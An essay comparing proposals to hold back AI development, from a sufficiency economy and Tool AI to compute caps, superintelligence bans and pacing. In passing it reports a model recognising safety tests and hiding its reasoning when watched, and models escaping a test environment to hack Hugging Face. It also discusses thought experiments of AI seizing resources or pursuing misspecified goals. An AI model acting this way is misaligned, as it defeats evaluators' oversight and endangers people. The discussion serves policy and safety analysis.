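A society that decided to hold AI back would have to say where it wanted to stop. Writers and politicians have proposed at least four places:

| Stopping point | What people would have enough of | How to measure the line | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economy aimed at enough | Basic needs, within ecological limits | Social and environmental indicators, with caps on energy and computing | Uses of AI that push an indicator the wrong way |
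| The models we already have | Help from AI | A date | Every more capable model |
| Tool AI | Most of the benefits people want from AI | How autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, or how much computing it uses | General systems that act by themselves, and some speed in curing diseases |
| A ceiling below superintelligence | Advocates rarely say | A legal definition, or the computing used in training | Superintelligence, perhaps for decades |

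Only the advocates of an economy that aims for enough argue mainly from sufficiency, and even they warn of danger. The others argue mainly from danger, and some add that people would lose little by stopping because they would still have enough.

### An economy aimed at enough

AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that it is also an economic problem, because companies that compete for growth are unlikely to build AI that serves human wellbeing. They want countries to aim to provide enough for everyone within ecological limits, and to use AI for that purpose.

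They give satisficing a stricter meaning than Simon did. A society must meet several thresholds at once, and a surplus of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another. In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be the level of a social good and *f*ᵢ its minimum, and let *y*ⱼ be the pressure on a natural system and *c*ⱼ its ceiling. People have enough when

*x*ᵢ ≥ *f*ᵢ for every *i*, and *y*ⱼ ≤ *c*ⱼ for every *j*

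Raworth's Doughnut provides the list of goods and ceilings.

O'Neill and colleagues apply this to an imaginary future in which AI improves health, education, connectivity and access to energy, and reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution, but worsens employment, equality, social cohesion, climate change and water use. Under the rule above, better health cannot compensate for lost jobs, though someone who only counted indicators might approve, since six improve and five get worse. But the rule gives little guidance when every available option misses some threshold, which is the world's situation today. A government can use it to judge when people have enough, but not to decide whether to put health or employment first until then.

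As a practical limit, they suggest capping data centres' energy use or the amount of computing, and taxing the environmental damage. An energy cap would limit pollution fairly reliably, but it would limit AI's capabilities much less. By their own estimates, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months, so a data centre with a fixed energy budget could do about six times as much computing after five years. The model size needed to reach a given score on a test of general knowledge has also halved about every three months, though that estimate comes from only five data points.

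Their proposal comes closest to a sufficiency argument when it calls for collective self-limitation, in which communities decide together what is enough. They fear that unlimited abundance would make people worse off, because the endless pursuit of pleasure can destroy the ability to enjoy anything. The book they cite for this is about addiction, so it is weak evidence about whole societies. They have better evidence that AI threatens work people care about. Across 417 occupations, estimates from 2013 suggested that the easiest jobs to automate were the ones people found less satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, after large language models arrived, that relationship weakened or even reversed. The jobs now exposed include teaching and therapy, and McKibben's worry about achievement would apply to them, although a teacher whose tasks AI can do has not necessarily lost the job.

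None of this sets a limit on how capable AI should become. O'Neill and colleagues prefer tools that people control to systems that act for themselves, but they also imagine AGI working out what people need and how to supply it with the fewest resources, so that societies could rely less on prices. Their idea of enough applies to consumption, and they seem willing to accept very powerful AI if it serves that goal.

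### Whether an AI would share its society's goals

Much of their case depends on a step from what a society pursues to what its AI systems will do. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, had already described one way this could happen. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals they give it. Governments leave markets alone, and companies let AI make more and more of their decisions. The companies that grow fastest are those that keep the most earnings. In a slightly simplified form, his equation for these retained earnings is

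*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

where *F* is the value of what companies produce, *wL* is wages, *iK* is what they pay to owners and lenders, *δK* is the wear on their equipment and *g* is tax.

Example (with invented numbers):

Two companies each produce goods worth 100, lose 10 to wear on equipment and pay 10 in tax. The first pays 50 in wages and 15 to its owners and lenders, so it keeps 15. The second has replaced most of its staff, pays 20 in wages and gives its owners and lenders nothing, so it keeps 60. The second can invest four times as much and will soon be the larger company.

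Companies whose machines pursue anything other than growth fall behind, so nobody has to program growth as a goal. Pueyo concludes that even senior managers and owners could lose their place in such an economy, and he hopes this will persuade some of them to support degrowth. He proposes an economy that promotes sufficiency and rewards companies for paying wages and using fewer resources. He admits that even then, deciding democratically on the best level of AI would not be easy.

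The thought experiment assumes that politics hardly interferes, but workers who lost their wages and investors who lost their dividends would have strong reasons to demand new laws. Pueyo answers that by then governments may depend too heavily on markets, and that companies would have become better at shaping what people want.

O'Neill and colleagues claim more directly that people who build AGI in an economy devoted to growth would be training it to pursue exponential growth. But companies train a language model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and GDP is not part of either step.

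The economy affects the result of AI development, mainly through how much care developers take. In a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says that testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and by her account OpenAI released it anyway. A company under less pressure from rivals might have waited, so O'Neill and colleagues are probably right that a different economy would produce more careful development.

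A post-growth economy would not solve the technical problem of giving an AI the right goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. People may state the goal badly, or they may state it well and the system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. For example, if engineers told an AI to bring humanity into the Doughnut, it might find that the easiest way to stay below the ecological ceilings was to have far fewer people.

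Giving an AI thresholds to meet, instead of something to maximise, may not stop it from acquiring ever more resources or using force. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. An AI that tried to maximise the probability of meeting every threshold in the Doughnut would have the same problem. Engineers could tell it to stop once the probability reached 99 per cent, but it might still choose a plan that reached 99 per cent by force.

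An AI that harms nobody therefore requires both good engineering and an economy that puts it to decent use. Pueyo's story has the good engineering but lacks such an economy, while O'Neill and colleagues write mostly about the economy. A new economic goal also would not end competition between states, since the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons even though it had no shareholders to satisfy.

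### The models we already have

A much simpler proposal would be to stop at today's models. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. She adds that people are "nowhere near making the most" of current AI, which could still transform science, medicine and the economy. She wants a slowdown because of the danger, and makes this claim to show that people would give up little.

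Rodriguez gives no figures for how much of current AI is used, but her claim fits the history of other technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that the spread of earlier technologies was slow and uncertain, and treats this as a lesson for AI.

The implications of slow adoption for a freeze on AI development depend on why adoption is slow. If firms have not got round to using what AI can do, they could go on catching up for years after development stopped. But if they hold back because current models make too many mistakes, a freeze would make that problem permanent.

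The rest of a firm's work can limit how much it gains from AI. A software company that writes code faster with AI still has to decide what to build, check the code and find customers. These are examples of what Jones calls weak links, and a better model might not speed them up much.

A freeze would probably still allow further gains from existing models for many years, but these might not transform the economy. O'Neill and colleagues report that forecasts based only on recent models, such as GPT-4, range from a marginal effect on world output to an increase of a few per cent over a decade. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that companies will build AGI, which a freeze would prevent. The models of late 2026 are more capable than GPT-4, so using them fully could produce larger gains than the low forecasts suggest.

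Slow adoption can also support the opposite conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. This is a fair reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, because employers would have to adopt AI first. It is a weaker reply to warnings about hacking, because an attacker can use AI against a company that has never adopted it.

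Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Anyone who wants to stop at the models we already have must either accept the danger from models like this or set the limit lower.

It is also unclear why the line should be today. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, says that people have only scratched the surface of what current AI systems can do. Rodriguez uses almost the same words about the much more capable systems of late 2026. If companies release new models faster than people learn to use the old ones, some capability will always be unused, and someone could call AI "enough" in any year. Anyone who picks a date, as H.F. picked 2010, needs a reason for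 that date.

### Tool AI

A line could also depend on the kind of AI rather than the year. In a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping short of AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general or very capable. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre would allow both and, under careful control, many systems that combine two of the properties. He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans.

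Because autonomy and generality are hard to measure, he would also cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Developers whose systems came close to combining all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm they caused even if they had been careful.

A cap on computing needs rules for counting it. Otherwise, a company could train a small model on the answers of a huge one and report only the small model's computing. *Keep the Future Human* describes a method that counts every computation that could have changed an AI's output, so the huge model's computing would count towards the small one's total. The count goes back only to the point where a person significantly changed the data.

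Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by relying on tools, since doctors, chemists and biologists could use them to work much faster. This is the second half of premise 2, that people can get what matters without the technology. He acknowledges that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that waiting has an advantage over rushing, because almost everyone would still get the benefits of AGI later if people learned to build it safely.

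Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the wait is. About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 620 million would die during a ten-year delay and more than 3 billion during a fifty-year one. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk for longer lives than for faster growth. Aguirre's claim holds only if Tool AI provides much of the medical progress as well as the economic growth.

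Most of Aguirre's argument is about danger, but some of it would still apply if engineers solved the alignment problem. He expects AGI to concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and to replace people in work and decision-making, even if it does what its makers want. He also sees AGI as a second species on Earth that would take the future away from humans, which is close to McKibben's argument about loss. But in *Keep the Future Human* he says people could still choose to go beyond his limit after strong guarantees of safety and a worldwide discussion, so it need not be permanent.

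Bengio and colleagues propose a tool they call Scientist AI. One part of it would form theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how probable each answer is. Suppose patients on a certain drug have fewer strokes. A Scientist AI might offer three explanations, with a probability for each, and suggest an experiment to distinguish them. Human scientists would decide whether to carry out the experiment.

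Bengio and colleagues, unlike Aguirre, would not limit the computing power of a Scientist AI. They expect more computing power to make it safer, because its training has a single best solution and adding more brings the system closer to it. A cap that makes sense for agents might therefore make a Scientist AI less reliable. No such system existed when they wrote, and testing their claim would require building one.

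Bengio and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle, without claiming that people have enough. One use they foresee for Scientist AI is helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely, so for them it may be a stage on the way to superintelligence.

A common objection to both proposals is that people can easily turn a tool into an agent:

1. Ask the tool which action is most likely to achieve a goal, such as raising a company's profits.
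2. Write a short program that carries out the answer.
3. Give the result back to the tool and ask for the next action.

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, programmers were running it in a loop to carry out tasks, using a program called AutoGPT. It often got stuck repeating itself, mainly because GPT-4 made too many mistakes over a long series of steps. A better model would work better in the same loop. Customers also have good reason to want such systems, since most people would prefer one that books their flight to one that explains how to book it.

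Bengio and colleagues take precautions against agency arising inside the model. For example, a Scientist AI would make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so it has no reason to influence events. Somebody else could still turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones, but this works only if the operator leaves it on. Aguirre admits that users can usually remove a published model's safeguards, so he wants strict limits on which models developers may publish. With those limits, tool AI could still be much safer than the present course, but governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them.

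### A ceiling below superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a ceiling is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

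The condition about scientific consensus makes this a safety pause. The condition about public support leaves room for a sufficiency argument, since voters could accept that superintelligence was safe and still reject it because they had enough. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but people can dislike the speed and still want the benefits, so we can't infer how they would vote on a safe superintelligence.

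*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to put such a ban into effect. Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs) and monitor those above 10²². People could continue to use existing AI.

These limits are well below the computing used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what they would allow. They want a large safety margin because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and because better methods let developers do more each year with the same computing. For the second reason, they would also restrict some research on AI methods. They admit that people would lose useful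 AI, possibly for decades, and that the United States would lose its lead.

Scher and colleagues argue from danger alone that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. But whether people should accept that chance also depends on what they would gain. On the scale used earlier, where present wellbeing is 100 and extinction is 0, a 10 per cent risk is worth taking if success would raise wellbeing above about 111. Bostrom thinks longer lives alone could raise it far above that. A person who rejects the gamble must think the gain would be too small, that the loss of humanity matters more than the sum of individual deaths, or that nobody has the right to take the gamble for others. An argument from danger may therefore still rely on something like premise 4, even if its author never mentions having enough.

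In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Casar told voters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause work on the most powerful systems until a new government department had enough staff and had written safety rules.

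A ban on AI that is better than people at "most" tasks is stricter than it sounds. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that rates AI on ten kinds of human ability, where GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57 per cent. These figures measure progress towards human-level ability, so GPT-5 was not superintelligent by this test. But a court would need an agreed list of tasks to decide whether the ban covered a later model, and judging whether an AI *could* plan how to disempower humanity would be harder still.

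Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence justify it by the danger, although a ban with no end date resembles a limit based on sufficiency. If someone later proved that superintelligence was safe, the supporters would have to repeal the ban or defend it on other grounds, such as the claim that people already had enough.

### Asking for time

The leaders of several AI companies have asked for something much weaker. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly and "make wise use of the time we gain" (quoted in Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI*, 2026). As a first step, Anthropic would permanently give outside evaluators the same kind of access to its systems that its employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call for a slower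 pace.

Amodei wants the same advances to arrive later, and says nothing about having enough. Sanders replied that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says slowing down would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. That would be true only if nobody could use the extra time to make AI safer. Persuasion comes close to claiming that nobody could when it says no technical solution is in sight. If safety research makes steady progress, a slower pace should help, as it does in several of Bostrom's models.

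Rodriguez compares two ways of enforcing a slowdown. One is a system of checkpoints, under which a company could continue until its model became dangerously capable, and would then have to pause until it could prove that it could control the model. But the proof has to come from safety tests, and Astra could recognise many of those. It also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

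Under a speed limit, governments would set a maximum amount of computing for training a model and raise it slowly. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every five months, which means it grows tenfold in roughly a year and a half. If the legal maximum doubled every two years, a tenfold increase would take more than six and a half years. Better training methods would bring the same gains in capability sooner. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly matched the best American models with a fraction of their computing.

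Supporters of bans and supporters of pacing can agree on some of these measures for now, but they would disagree once AI was safe enough to satisfy Amodei. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, but said the situation was so urgent that it required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to act without waiting for another warning.

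### If people had stopped at GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers, on safety grounds, to pause training anything more powerful for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. Suppose governments had instead declared GPT-4 to be enough, and had somehow made every country keep to that limit.

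A limit on training compute would not have worked for long. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 is much better at mathematics and programming, and took about a fifth as much to train. Suppose instead that the limit had applied to ability, so that no general-purpose model could do more than GPT-4, but researchers could still develop narrow systems for particular tasks.

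Most of the medical benefits described earlier would still have occurred. Insilico designed rentosertib before GPT-4 existed, and the Swedish breast-screening trial began in 2021 with a narrow system. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is also narrow and older than GPT-4. The assistant in the Nairobi clinics used GPT-4o, a somewhat stronger successor, so patients there might have had a slightly worse assistant.

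Some economic benefits would have remained too. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an assistant based on a model older than GPT-4 raised productivity by about 14 per cent.

The clearest loss would have been in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. GPT-4 could not have produced anything similar, although OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors. People would also have lost most of the recent gains in programming. Scientific discoveries are harder to count. Anthropic said in September that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

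On the other hand, stopping at GPT-4 would have avoided the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. GPT-4 could not have carried out such a long series of steps. But it could already write fraudulent emails and false news stories, so stopping at GPT-4 would not have prevented those harms.

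A permanent limit at GPT-4 would also have left people knowing less about the danger. Much of the evidence that models recognise safety tests comes from stronger systems. Advocates of the limit would have had only theory and small experiments to persuade voters who were losing real benefits.

Judged by needs, the result supports the case for sufficiency fairly well. Most of the medical benefits remain, and nobody needed a new mathematical proof to get food, housing or schooling. But three and a half years is a short time. A new drug often takes ten years to reach patients, so the medical value of the stronger models may not be visible until the 2030s. The lack of a catastrophe so far also doesn't show that developers were right to continue, because a foolish risk can still turn out well.

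Nobody in March 2023 could have listed these gains and incidents. A government setting a limit then would have had to guess at both, and uncertainty about the benefits would have mattered as much as uncertainty about the danger.

Example (with invented numbers):

Suppose that going beyond GPT-4 carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, present wellbeing is 100, and extinction counts as 0. Suppose also that success is equally likely to raise wellbeing to 110 or to 101.

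- If the government has to decide without knowing which, the average benefit of success is 105.5 and the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 × 105.5, or about 100.2. It should go ahead, but only just.
- If it knew that success meant 110, it should go ahead and expect 104.5.
- If it knew that success meant 101, going ahead would be worth only about 96, so it should stop and keep 100.

Finding out first would raise the expected value to about 102.3, the average of 104.5 and 100. The knowledge is therefore worth about two points, which is more than the government gains by going ahead without it.

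It is hard to find out how much AI would be enough without building more than that. Narrow systems can show whether AI helps with a particular disease, and several of the medical trials did this with no risk of losing control, but they cannot show what a much more capable general system would do. Before it knows what AI will be able to do, a government can at least measure the needs it wants to meet, using figures such as how many children die before the age of five. It could then set its threshold in terms of those needs and allow an exception if nothing safer would meet one of them. A limit such as "no better than GPT-4" doesn't offer this guidance, because it specifies how capable AI may be but not what people still lack.
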